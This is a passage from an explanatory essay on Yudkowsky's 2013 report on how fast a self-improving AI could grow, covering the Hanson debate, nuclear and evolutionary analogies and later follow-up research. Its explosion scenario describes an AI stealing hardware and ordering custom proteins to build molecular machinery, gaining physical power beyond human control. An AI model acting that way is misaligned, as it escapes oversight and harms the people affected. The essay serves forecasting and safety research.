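# Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" and the research programme it proposed

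## The question before 2013 and how the report posed it

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is a technical report by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. It is about how fast an artificial intelligence could make itself smarter, and what that speed depends on. MIRI released the 93-page text on 29 April 2013, and Yudkowsky last modified it that September. In the announcement, he said it was 40,000 words long and presented it as a compact "and hopefully more coherent" successor to his long 2008 blog argument with the economist Robin Hanson. He thinks the process could be very fast, but he presents the question as open and asks economists and modellers to formalise it.

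### Good's argument and the missing models

The idea comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky quotes the passage but stops just before that condition.

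Good's argument gives a reason to expect improvement, but its conclusion also depends on how large each improvement is and what it costs, which the argument doesn't settle. If each machine beats its designer by half the margin by which that designer beat its own, the machines keep improving forever, but their total gain never exceeds twice the first margin. Good made one guess about cost, which was that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, doubling the expense would probably produce ultraintelligence. He offered no derivation. The philosopher David Chalmers later isolated the premise Good needed and called it the proportionality thesis, which holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

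Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, surveyed the available mathematical models in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010). He found many, but nearly all were about other subjects. In many of them, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its own level raised to some power. Growth is exponential if that power is exactly one. If the power is even slightly higher, growth is hyperbolic, so the doubling time keeps shrinking and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Economists mostly regarded an infinite result as absurd and chose equations that excluded it. Sandberg thought this hasty, since a formula can describe the present well even if it breaks down later.

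One older model comes fairly close to Good's loop. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined machines of roughly human ability joining the community of computer scientists, with the price of computing falling faster as that community grew. Sandberg worked through the equations and found that the community becomes infinite after 4.62 years at one level of spending and after 11.11 years at a tenth of that level. But the model counts extra computing power as extra researchers, and it leaves out whether a smarter researcher can design one smarter still. Sandberg ended by pointing out a "notable lack of models" of an intelligence explosion. He suspected that this was both the most important problem in the field and the hardest, because a solution seems to require some understanding of minds beyond the human level, or at least a bound on what they can do.

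### The debate with Hanson

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued over the same gap in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts, along with guest contributions by Carl Shulman and James Miller. A takeoff is the transition from AI near human level to AI far above it, and "foom" is their word for a takeoff so fast that people have little time to react.

Hanson reasoned from economic history. He had modelled world output over the last two million years as three periods of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. In Sandberg's summary, the economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Each switch multiplied the growth rate by between 140 and 250, and another of that size would cut the doubling time to a week or two. A separate model of Hanson's, in which computers become able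 to replace skilled workers, gave doubling times of months.

The machines Hanson mainly had in mind were ems, software emulations of scanned human brains. An economy can copy an em as fast as it can build hardware, whereas people take decades to grow up. Yudkowsky grants that this is already a startling forecast. But Hanson did not expect one project to own the result. He argued that the leading em project could hardly be much more than a year ahead of its rivals, that most gains in efficiency would come from many small improvements, and that information about them would leak. His favourite precedent was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart assembled a skilled team to do that and gave the public its first look at the mouse in 1968, but within a few years he had lost most of his funding.

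Shulman replied that ems might break the pattern even without smarter AI. A project could scan a few loyal experts and run millions of copies. The copies would all start with the same aims, so they would form a more cohesive cartel than any human one. Hanson doubted this because twins fight and ideologues split into factions.

Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff, meaning one inside a single project. His main reason was a feedback loop that he thought earlier history lacked. Humans had improved their tools and knowledge while their brains stayed much the same, but an AI could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond, so that it compounds, instead of spending it, so that total receipts grow only linearly. He argued that a chain of such loops should either stall almost at once or keep accelerating, because steady growth at a pace comfortable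 for humans would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

Hanson estimated a less than 1 percent chance that a hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky's estimate was over 10 percent. They debated again in 2011, in person, at the trading firm Jane Street. They disagreed partly about method, above all about how far past economic transitions can guide a forecast about AI.

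In his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't believe any mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff, and he stuck to the qualitative claim. In the report, five years later, he asked for curves. He still didn't expect them to predict a precise trajectory, but he expected them to give some help in distinguishing a process that dies out from one that blows up.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

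Yudkowsky wanted a model of the return on cognitive reinvestment. A system can use part of its capacity for thought to gain more of it, by buying or designing hardware, running faster, or finding better algorithms for itself or a successor. The return is the extra capacity it gains, which it can then use in the same way.

Yudkowsky calls the subject microeconomics because economists routinely study agents that compare several investments, buy where resources are cheapest and work around obstacles. Physicists studying a reactor don't have to account for such behaviour. As he remarks, if you push a neutron-absorbing rod into a heap of uranium bricks, the bricks will not try to push it back out. An AI short of computing power might rent more, redesign its software to need less, or steal access to poorly secured machines, and economists have tools for analysing even theft. "Micro" refers to the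 focus on particular decision-makers, which for him include well-coordinated groups, rather than on inflation or unemployment.

Yudkowsky deliberately leaves the word "intelligence" loosely defined. His working definition is efficient optimisation across many domains, roughly the ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities, with few resources and in many different fields. He doesn't insist on it, because a definition can presuppose an answer. One rival definition equated self-improvement with an increase in the algorithmic complexity of an isolated program. Under that definition, self-improvement provably goes no faster than the logarithm of time. Yudkowsky replies that nothing ties this quantity to the ability to invent powerful technology, so the proof doesn't answer the practical question.

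The report also sets aside several related questions. One is whether an AI would want to improve as fast as it can. It might not, though Yudkowsky thinks most goals would give it a reason to. He asks how fast it could improve if it tried, since nobody needs to design a restrained AI if the maximum rate is slow anyway. Another is whether governments could monitor and stop the process. He wanted to avoid a circular argument in which someone says an explosion doesn't matter because monitors would prevent it, then says the failure of monitoring doesn't matter because an explosion is impossible. He also doesn't try to predict arrival dates, which he lists among the things people would like to know but probably can't. These exclusions make the problem manageable for an economist with no background in AI safety or international politics. They also mean that an answer would give an upper limit on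 speed rather than a forecast of what will happen.

### Fermi's pile and the number k

Yudkowsky makes the question concrete with a number from nuclear physics. On 2 December 1942, in a rackets court at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team started the first human-made self-sustaining fission reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. Whether the reaction could sustain itself depended on k, the neutron multiplication factor, which is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces through the fissions it causes.

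When k is below 1, each generation of neutrons is smaller than the last, and the total is finite. At k = 0.9 a stray neutron leads to ten neutrons in all, counting itself, and at k = 0.99 to a hundred. So each time Fermi's team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out a few more inches, the radiation rose and then levelled off at a new height. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the radiation would keep rising. k was now 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down after twenty-eight minutes. Those fourteen doublings increased the level about sixteen thousand times.

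The slow pace was due in large part to luck in the physics, and to Fermi's understanding of it. Fissioning uranium releases most of its neutrons immediately (the prompt neutrons), but about 0.6 percent come later, from the decay of fission products. With prompt neutrons alone, the pile's k was 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. The delayed neutrons raised k above 1, so the reaction could not grow without waiting for them. Had k been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

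At a k of 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,156 rounds with or without the delayed neutrons. A round lasts roughly a tenth of a second on average with them and less than a ten-thousandth of a second without them, so k alone does not determine how fast the reaction grows. A modeller of self-improving AI likewise needs both the return per round and the time a round takes. For the same return per round, an AI that must wait for a new chip factory would improve much more slowly than one that can rewrite its code within a day.

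Yudkowsky had already told the story of the pile in a November 2008 post, and in both the post and the report he limits the conclusions he draws from it. He notes that uranium atoms aren't intelligent and says he isn't arguing by analogy. A neutron does the same thing every time, whereas an AI has to find a new improvement each round, so its k could only be an average over many rounds. Fermi also understood his atoms well enough to calculate that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, but no one had a comparable theory of cognitive algorithms.

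### Fizzle, combustion, explosion

The report then sketches three positions, one for each range of k.

In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below one. The argument is that most search problems grow exponentially, so each further step in performance takes a multiple of the work the last one took. If an AI spends an amount of cognitive work w on improving itself, it gets back only log(w). Feeding that gain back in gives log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 1000 and natural logarithms, the first round yields 6.908, the second yields 6.915, and the third adds about seven millionths. Near w = 1000 the logarithm has a slope of one thousandth, so each round adds about a thousandth of what the previous round added, which makes the metaphorical k about 0.001. In the accompanying scenario, engineers build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but a million copies accomplish only logarithmically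 more than one, and hiring people stays cheaper. Even Moore's Law, the long-running doubling in the number of transistors on a chip, breaks down, partly because faster chips accomplish too little to pay for new factories.

The April draft used a different formula, a sum of nested logarithms: log(w) + log(log(w)) + log(log(log(w))) and so on. Yudkowsky wrote that this would converge quickly, but readers pointed out that it doesn't. If w is 1000, the first four terms are 6.908, 1.933, 0.659 and −0.417, and the next is undefined because a negative number has no real logarithm. One reader suggested counting any negative term as zero, which would mean that work below some threshold brings no gain. The later version used the expression above.

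A reader also raised a more basic complaint, asking in what units one measures cognitive work. The expression log(w + log(w)) adds a performance gain to an amount of work, as though the two were the same kind of thing. The result also depends on whether the AI's gains accumulate. The revised sequence settles because each round starts again from the original 1000 and adds only the latest gain. If the AI instead keeps every gain, the total rises from 1000 to 1006.9 and then 1013.8, and it never settles. It takes about 140 rounds to double, and each later doubling takes longer. This is still not an explosion, but the phrase "logarithmic returns" covers both this continuing growth and the sequence that settles.

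On the "intelligence combustion" view, k is slightly above one. World output has grown roughly exponentially for decades as clever agents reinvested their discoveries, and replacing humans with AIs need not change that pattern. Any single AI would contribute little beside more than seven billion people, so growth would speed up gradually as AI labour became cheaper, perhaps reaching the doubling times of a month to a year that Hanson had predicted. Yudkowsky attributes the rough view to Hanson but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

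In the "intelligence explosion" scenario, the prompt k is well above one. The argument draws on human evolution and on people's inability, so far, to use the gains from science to build larger or faster brains. The first AI to achieve sustained returns rewrites its own software and buys or steals far more hardware, without waiting for new factories. By the time those gains run out, it is intelligent enough to predict how proteins fold. It emails commercial laboratories to order custom proteins, uses them to build molecular machinery, and then uses that machinery to build much faster processors.

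Yudkowsky warns that these are points on a spectrum that combines several independent quantities into one. The combustion case, for example, joins a claim about returns, that k is only just above one, to a claim about who collects them, that no single AI matters much compared with the world economy. A modeller could accept either claim and reject the other.

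## The report's case for a fast takeoff and the first objections

Yudkowsky spends most of the report defending the explosion scenario, which requires four things. An AI must be able to make large gains by doing better computer science than its builders. It must do this on hardware it already has or can rent quickly. It must be able to keep reinvesting the gains until it is far ahead of human thinkers. Finally, it must be able to turn that lead into power over the physical world.

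The condition about hardware matters because gains compound. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. An AI that reinvested the hourly returns for a year would end up with about 6,300 times what it started with, so the AI in his scenario doesn't wait for new chip factories.

### Past trends or underlying causes

Before he argues for any of this, Yudkowsky lists growth records that might bear on it, and they show different patterns. Exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only a linear rise in rating. Better algorithms can raise the rating with less computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations a second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on about a fifth of that. World output grows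 exponentially. So does the number of scientific papers, though Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more from 1970 to 2010 than from 1930 to 1970. He concludes that a forecaster needs a causal model that fits all of these curves and should not pick one of them as the curve for AI.

Hanson distrusted such models. He preferred the outside view, which forecasts from similar past cases without modelling the details of the present one. Experiments on planning support this approach, since people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately from last year's date than by picturing this year's errands. Hanson's past cases were the arrival of animal brains and the growth transitions he had modelled, and he thought another such jump might already be overdue. He also warned that new abstractions are far too easy to invent, so people should show that one works on familiar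 matters before they apply it to remote ones.

Yudkowsky answered with the Lucas critique. Economists had observed the Phillips curve, a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. The Fed then stopped trying in order to push unemployment lower, but employers and workers came to expect inflation and the curve shifted. The economist Robert Lucas concluded that predicting a new policy's effects requires modelling the causes beneath the trend, which economists call microfoundations. Yudkowsky argued that human brains of roughly constant design are among the causes of every technological trend on record, and that AI would change that cause.

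He also complains that everyone who takes the outside view picks a different reference class of past cases. Hanson compares AI to farming and industry, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil compares it to Moore's Law. One online critic grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true. Yudkowsky grants that modellers disagree about causes too, and that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. But he thinks people can at least check a proposed cause against evidence, whereas he doesn't know how two people with different reference classes are supposed to proceed.

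In Hanson's model, the economy grows by copying ems, which never become larger or better designed. Yudkowsky took this to imply that such improvements would bring low returns. After reading a draft, Hanson replied that a model can omit factors without its author thinking them negligible, and that "it is usually impossible not to do so". Yudkowsky printed the reply and agreed, but argued that these omissions all biased the forecast downward. That seems right for the factors he names, but a simple model can also omit obstacles, so his point doesn't settle whether the forecast is too low overall.

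A post on the economics site Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that any takeoff would be gradual and decentralised. Its author went further than Hanson in preferring observation to imagination, and was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all.

### Moore's Law with the researchers running on the chips

Kurzweil's chart of Moore's Law continued at a steady pace past the point where a $1,000 computer would match a human brain, and on to a billion brains. When they met, Yudkowsky asked him why the pace wouldn't change once minds that powerful existed. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence was what would keep the trend going. For the pace to stay steady, chip design would have to get harder at the same rate as the designers got better, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect that.

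He instead imagines the researchers running on their own chips. If human researchers double computing speed every 18 months, then after the first doubling, researchers running on the chips would think twice as fast. The second doubling would therefore take 9 months, the third 4.5, and so on. These times add up to 36 months, at which point the speed would be infinite.

This version is too slow because it keeps the researchers at their old speed until each doubling is complete. If their speed rises continuously with that of the chips, the equation is ds/dt = (ln 2/18) × s², where s is speed relative to the start and t is time in months. Its solution, s = 1/(1 − t × ln 2/18), reaches infinity at t = 18/ln 2, or about 26 months.

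Yudkowsky doesn't believe either number. He uses them to support the qualitative conclusion that faster researchers should beat the old trend. An objector can reply that chips get harder to improve. But to keep the self-designing chips on an 18-month doubling, the difficulty would have to rise so steeply that a fixed team of human researchers could have made only linear progress.

Real chipmakers did not use a fixed team, however. Yudkowsky notes that Intel's research effort grew exponentially over the generations, though it doubled more slowly than computing power did. On the simplest assumption, that speed is a power of cumulative effort, the growth in effort delays the runaway but does not prevent it. For instance, if effort had doubled every 36 months, the limit would move from 26 months to about 52.

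Readers raised the more practical objection that computers already did a substantial part of chip design in 2013, yet progress had not become hyperbolic. One reader attributed this to the work that people still did. If a tenth of the work stays at human speed, the whole process can never go more than ten times faster. And even with no people involved, companies would have to build factories, which takes time and costs more with each generation of chips.

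An unsigned 2013 blog post, *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, disputed the premise that the researchers had stayed the same. Engineers' DNA may not have changed in a century, but their education, software and machines improved all along. If so, the 18-month doubling already includes some of the feedback that Yudkowsky's calculation adds, and he counts that part twice.

These objections weaken the calculation more than Yudkowsky's overall case. At seventeen he had first asked what happens when computers do the research, but by 2013 he no longer thought Moore's Law would matter much. Serial processor speed had fallen off its trend in 2004, and he expected most of the gains to come from better algorithms.

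### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky relies mainly on human evolution as evidence for the returns on better algorithms. Natural selection improved hominid brains through random mutation and recombination, without foresight, and the process itself hardly changed. If each step up in intelligence had needed ten times as much optimisation as the last, progress should have slowed drastically. But the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from there to *Homo sapiens* took about 1.8 million.

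Those markers are somewhat arbitrary, as he admits, so he adds an argument from population genetics. If a mutation gives its bearer a fitness of 1 + s, where the population average is 1, it has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. Spreading takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. With s = 0.03 and N = 500,000, the chance is 6 percent and the time about 875 generations. With a tenth of that advantage, the chance drops to 0.6 percent and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. So if improvements to the brain had brought rapidly shrinking benefits, they would have stopped spreading through the population.

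The argument has a loophole because its formulas measure fitness, which depends on more than thinking ability. If everyone tried to mate with whoever seemed smartest, even by a slight margin, a tiny gain in intelligence could lead to many more offspring. Yudkowsky accepts that this would weaken the argument somewhat. He also accepts that selection probably favoured brains more strongly in hominids than in other apes, so a short period could contain a lot of optimisation. But he argues that the resulting gap between humans and chimpanzees must then be large too.

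An AI could use each gain in its intelligence to find the next, whereas *Homo erectus* did not design *Homo sapiens*. Because of this loop, Yudkowsky already expected in 2008 that an AI's progress would either stall or keep accelerating. The loop could start with an AI less capable than Good's ultraintelligent machine. His median guess for the starting point is an AI far more capable than an improved optimising compiler but far less capable than many copies of a sped-up von Neumann.

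This argument assumes that engineers won't struggle with problems that blind selection solved without difficulty. Yudkowsky thinks they likely won't, because engineers can plan a whole design in advance. For example, they routinely use freely rotating wheels, which evolution has produced in only a handful of cases. He also considers anthropic bias, the possibility that intelligence almost never evolves and observers exist only on the rare planets where it did, but he thinks the time since *Australopithecus* is too short to contain such an improbable step.

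Brain size provides a separate argument. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, which the body could otherwise spend on its immune system, for example. Selection should shift energy between the two until an extra unit brings the same benefit in either. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19 percent, and further thinking brought little benefit, the brain should shrink. Hominid brains grew instead, and human brains are now about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Better algorithms must therefore have raised the marginal return on brain tissue, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light in total. But a modeller can infer only the direction of the effect from this, not how much a fixed algorithm gains from more hardware.

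One reader pointed out that hominid brains had not grown for at least 100,000 years. Yudkowsky allowed that the returns on brain size may have levelled off, but doubted that the birth canal had stopped the growth, since some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived. Another reader found this unconvincing, because a species at the limit set by the birth canal would still have mostly successful births, along with the frequent deaths in childbirth seen before modern medicine. If the second reader is right, the end of brain growth is weak evidence for diminishing returns.

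A different explanation for human success is that language, and later writing, let discoveries accumulate across many people and generations. A species can cross that threshold only once, so a smarter-than-human AI need not gain what humans gained over chimpanzees. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have barely crossed it, because they can't copy skills from one head to another as AIs could. He also gives the counterargument that going from no sharing to a little may be worth more than going from a little to almost perfect sharing. He concedes that growth records can hardly settle the matter, and in the end relies on a judgement that a species as young as ours is unlikely to have crossed every important threshold already.

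Yudkowsky's disagreement with Hanson is partly about this. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson could change his view of intelligence if he saw single large innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance, and evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would particularly influence him. Yudkowsky has little direct evidence of such differences. He writes that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, but he infers that they also have better algorithms, arguing that evolution would have produced human intelligence much sooner if size alone had been enough.

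### More minds, faster minds or better minds

With a given amount of computing power, one could run more minds, larger minds, faster minds or better-designed ones. Yudkowsky ranks better design as bringing the greatest returns, followed by larger size or higher speed, and then by greater numbers.

Yudkowsky ranks speed above quantity because a fast processor can imitate several slow ones working in parallel, but the reverse isn't always possible, since some steps can't begin until others have finished. He ranks quality above both because no number of chimpanzees could do the intellectual work of a human. He guesses that replacing a group of researchers with ten times as many, each with a brain a fifth as large, would probably be no improvement, though he admits to "considerable handwaving". Fast thinkers might also have to wait for slow experiments, as particle physicists already queue for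 accelerators. But most laboratories close at night, which suggests to Yudkowsky that most research is limited by the researchers.

Yudkowsky's most vivid evidence that adding more brains has limits is a chess game. In 1999 Kasparov played over the internet against a World Team in which more than 50,000 people took part at least once. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. By Yudkowsky's count, one brain with about 10¹⁴ synapses had beaten a group with about 10¹⁸. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's forum, which let him follow their thinking while they had no access to his. Yudkowsky added a note that this weakened the evidence substantially.

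In the comments on *New report*, Yudkowsky's post announcing the text, one participant thought that teams of up to five people scale almost linearly and that severe losses begin in groups of a hundred or more. Another argued that one more player in a team of thousands mostly re-examines moves that others had already considered. Computers divide such a search more easily, so large human groups may be a poor guide to how well many copies of an AI would work together. A reader suggested having rated players compete in teams of two, three and four, which would give much better data than one famous game.

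Yudkowsky thinks science scales badly too, since the number of scientists has risen enormously while progress has stayed roughly constant. He mostly blames human institutions and the slowness of speech and schooling, which AI copies could largely avoid. Another possibility is that discoveries get harder, which would slow the copies too. One commenter thought this more likely and gave the example of CERN, where thousands of people work for decades on results that no small team could produce. Yudkowsky says the sociology of science isn't really his field, and nothing in the report shows which explanation is right.

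Yudkowsky's low opinion of added hardware has held up badly. He wrote that the story of AI had mostly been about software, and that predicting its arrival by graphing Moore's Law seemed "entirely pointless". Since about 2020, however, language models have improved fairly predictably as developers trained them with more computing power and data, and companies have spent many billions of dollars on chips and data centres. Better algorithms also contributed. He had allowed that hardware alone might push an AI past the critical point, as extra bricks did for Fermi's pile, but he had no way to estimate the chance. If progress depends heavily on new hardware, the loop includes the slow chip factories that he hoped to leave out.

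### Protein folding as the way into the physical world

The AI in Yudkowsky's scenario gains material power quickly by predicting how proteins fold and designing some that can build molecular machinery. Readers of the draft disagreed about whether any computer could do this. Some pointed out that versions of the folding problem are NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case in reasonable time. Others answered that cells fold proteins without solving the worst cases, and that an engineer could ignore those cases too.

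The optimists were right about protein structure prediction. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a system from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), largely solved the problem for single proteins. But it was a specialised program that people had designed and trained on known structures, and it involved no self-improvement. It was also far from a general superintelligence, so solving the problem turned out to be a poor sign that an AI is close to one. DeepMind published the method and code in 2021, so rival groups could build on them.

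Molecular nanotechnology didn't follow, although Yudkowsky had written that it was liable to come "very soon thereafter" if structure prediction proved to be a purely cognitive problem. AlphaFold doesn't refute him, because he was imagining a superintelligence that would also do the design work. But it shows that predicting a protein's shape and building useful machines from proteins are separate achievements, and he gives much less argument for the second. He adds that a smarter mind would seek out opportunities nobody has thought of, but admits he doesn't know how anyone could test that argument.

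### One project or many

High returns don't by themselves mean that one project will pull ahead. Countries also get growing returns from knowledge, yet the leading economy doesn't pull ahead of the rest, because discoveries cross borders. Yudkowsky notes that China was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia at about 3, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Hominids did pull ahead of chimpanzees, and their genetic improvements could not spread to the chimpanzee population.

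Yudkowsky sketches two extremes of takeoff, one local and one global. In the local one, a few secretive projects build AIs so different from one another that they can't share improvements, and one project finds a basic algorithm that the others lack. In the global one, many similar AIs trade improvements freely, and each earns more by selling an innovation than by keeping it, so no AI can take off alone. That outcome wouldn't necessarily be good for people, who can't install the new algorithms in their own brains and might be left far behind.

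In Hanson's own description of the local case (Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*), a single AI and a small supporting team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, then find one big innovation in software architecture. Hanson doubted that innovations so large were likely.

Yudkowsky leans towards the local extreme mainly because he expects very high returns, which make even a short lead valuable. A project seven days ahead has an advantage of just over 1 percent if AI capability doubles once a year, but a factor of 128 if it doubles every day. In an extreme case that even he finds implausible, a trick that produced superintelligence within five seconds would leave rivals no time to find it too. Anyone who doubts that returns are so high therefore has little reason to accept that a single project would win.

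His lesser reason was the variety of AI designs in 2013, which made it hard to transfer improvements between them. However, the quick progress of open-source chess programs had persuaded Yudkowsky that the global scenario was "not completely unthinkable". Hanson expected successful methods to reduce the variety of designs, and this has largely happened. Most leading language models now use versions of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and many improvements to one model can be adapted to another.

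## The proposed research programme and who took it up, 2013 to 2021

Yudkowsky presents his arguments about hominids, chips and chess as informal reasoning. Near the end of the paper he proposes a way to formalise such reasoning, so that people could calculate what a position implies even while they disagree about whether it is true. He doesn't expect calculation to end the dispute, since macroeconomists have many exact models and still argue over which fit the world. He thinks most of the benefit would come from writing down hidden assumptions so that others can examine them.

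### The three steps

1. Take one speaker's position at a time and translate it into growth curves, meaning functions that relate cumulative investment to output. State which past observations the speaker thinks rule out which curves, and any further assumptions, such as that one curve must lie below another. Then work out what the surviving curves predict.
2. Put the positions into one common model, with a pool of curves from which a reader could reassemble each of them. Add a large table of which assumptions lead to which outcomes, and which observations supposedly count against them. Don't yet judge which position is most plausible.
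3. Build a range of models wide enough that something in it resembles reality, and give the simpler and more regular ones a higher prior probability. Update them on history, read off probabilities for any question of interest, and vary the assumptions to see how far the answers move.

For Yudkowsky's own argument from evolution, the first step would be to write down a curve on which each equal gain in intelligence takes ten times as much selection as the last. The modeller would then calculate from the curve when *Homo sapiens* should have appeared, and record that the fossils are far older than that. Yudkowsky would also have to define an equal gain, which his informal version leaves vague.

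In the third step, a modeller should keep every regular curve that the record allows and average over their predictions, rather than fit a single best curve, because nobody knows exactly how hard it was for natural selection to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. But the method can be too permissive. Moore's Law was steady for decades, and if a model can't reproduce that steadiness, its priors are too vague or it isn't learning enough from the data.

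Even if someone did all this well, Yudkowsky expected mostly yes-or-no answers to a handful of questions. He thought the answer on foom would be yes, because in his view most regular curves that don't lead to it are inconsistent with history, but he didn't claim to know exactly how fast it would be. He thought early attempts were more likely to end in "Dunno". He also admitted that if a trustworthy-looking model predicted no foom, he would probably expect to find a mistake in it.

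### Which questions seemed worth asking

Yudkowsky would have liked to forecast dates, but he ruled it out, citing a prediction that had failed. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated how much computing power would equal a human brain, and supercomputers reached that level in 2008, several years earlier than Moravec predicted, without becoming intelligent. Yudkowsky's own median date for strong AI was 45 years earlier than Shulman's. He also wanted to know whether smarter researchers are worth more to a project than a thousand times the computing power, and what an AI looks like just before an intelligence explosion, but he doubted that the method could help much with either question.

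He picked out three questions as both relevant to policy and possibly answerable:

- Could an AI that is less intelligent than a human, but better at modifying itself, set off an explosion? The answer affects how early people should worry.
- How steep is the self-improvement curve around the human level? If an AI has already used up the easy gains by then, the world may have time to react.
- Is early growth smooth or jerky? If it is smooth enough, a promising system that is growing slowly is less of a concern.

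He gave lower priority to some questions on which he already had an opinion, including whether Good's argument holds and whether a takeoff would be local or global. A formal argument on those questions would mainly help newcomers and outside academics. He wrote that he would get "little personal benefit" from a formal confirmation of foom, because it wouldn't change his policies. He therefore expected the programme to teach him little about the question that had started his debate with Hanson, unless he turned out to be wrong.

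### The terms

Yudkowsky estimated that the full project would take a PhD thesis, or several researchers with serious funding. Formalising a single position might be a smaller job, but still a difficult one. MIRI would sponsor work only if the hope of new answers justified the cost. It wanted models at least as good as its highly developed informal ones, with results that could settle its internal debates. It also wanted to trust that the researcher had no strong bias, including one towards a neutral or uncertain result.

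Candidates needed some mathematical economics, or at least the ability to write and solve differential equations. They also needed enough statistics to know what goes wrong when someone carelessly fits a model with many parameters, a good intuitive sense of what equations mean, a working knowledge of common biases, and a record of writing up results. They did not need to know the literature on the intelligence explosion already, because Yudkowsky thought they could learn it by skimming a few debates and talking to the few main participants.

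In his announcement, Yudkowsky said he wanted modellers who were interested in intelligence itself and not just in faster technological progress. In an online discussion, he said one of his aims was to "lure young economists" into looking at the problem, and another participant asked what the problem was. Alongside a public comment thread, MIRI ran a private mailing list that researchers had to apply to join, and it planned to publish its own work on the subject on the list first.

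### Grace's measurements

The clearest direct result came about three months after the report. Katja Grace, a visiting researcher who had also helped Yudkowsky with his research, collected records of how fast algorithms had improved. MIRI released the study on 2 August 2013, and it gave the purpose of the data as shedding light on intelligence explosion microeconomics. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, reported these rates:

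| Area | Progress |
|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true) | Solvers improved 5–15 percent a year in recent competitions |
| Chess | About 50 Elo rating points a year over four decades |
| Go (grouped with chess) | About one handicap stone a year over three decades |
| Factoring | The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades |
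| Physics simulations | Software and hardware contributed about equally |
| Mixed integer programming (optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers) | Some solvers roughly doubled in speed each year |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy |

A player with a 50-point Elo advantage can expect to score about 57 percent, so each year's best chess program would have been a modest favourite against the previous year's. Grace estimated that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware in the areas where she could separate the two. This fits poorly with Yudkowsky's view that progress in AI had come mostly from better software.

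Grace also found that improvements were mostly incremental and fairly smooth over a few years, which bears on Yudkowsky's question about whether growth is smooth or jerky. But progress varied widely around the averages, and some versions of one optimisation program brought more than five times as much progress as others. Grace also quotes an email from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, about an image recognition contest in October 2012 in which Geoffrey Hinton's team had an error rate of 15 percent and everyone else had 25 percent. LeCun wrote that the method was old and credited the win to a very efficient implementation on graphics processors, a large dataset and eight months of trying out tricks. That result helped start the boom in deep learning. AI Impacts later cautioned that Grace's figures stop in 2013 and that machine learning had since sped up.

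Grace lists several reasons to treat the figures as optimistic. People tend to report on fields that are improving quickly, and developers work hardest on whatever a benchmark measures. The study's main limitation for Yudkowsky's question is that it mostly measures outputs, while a return is output per unit of input. Grace could seldom tell how much skilled work had gone into an improvement. Even a one-person chess project borrows ideas from a larger community.

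Whether progress is accelerating also depends on the scale used to measure it. A chess program whose Elo rating rises linearly may be examining exponentially more positions. Grace suggested that the relevant scale for a self-improving system is probably the one that also measures the inputs. Her suggestion partly answered the reader who had asked what units Yudkowsky's cognitive work is measured in, but the data were still missing.

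Other researchers used Grace's study. Ajeya Cotra drew on a summary of its rates by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in her 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. She thus applied the data to the question about dates that Yudkowsky had set aside. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Thompson and Sherry (2022) cited Grace's work on satisfiability and factoring as a forerunner of their survey, which covered 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers.

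### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute, gave the problem a compact formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

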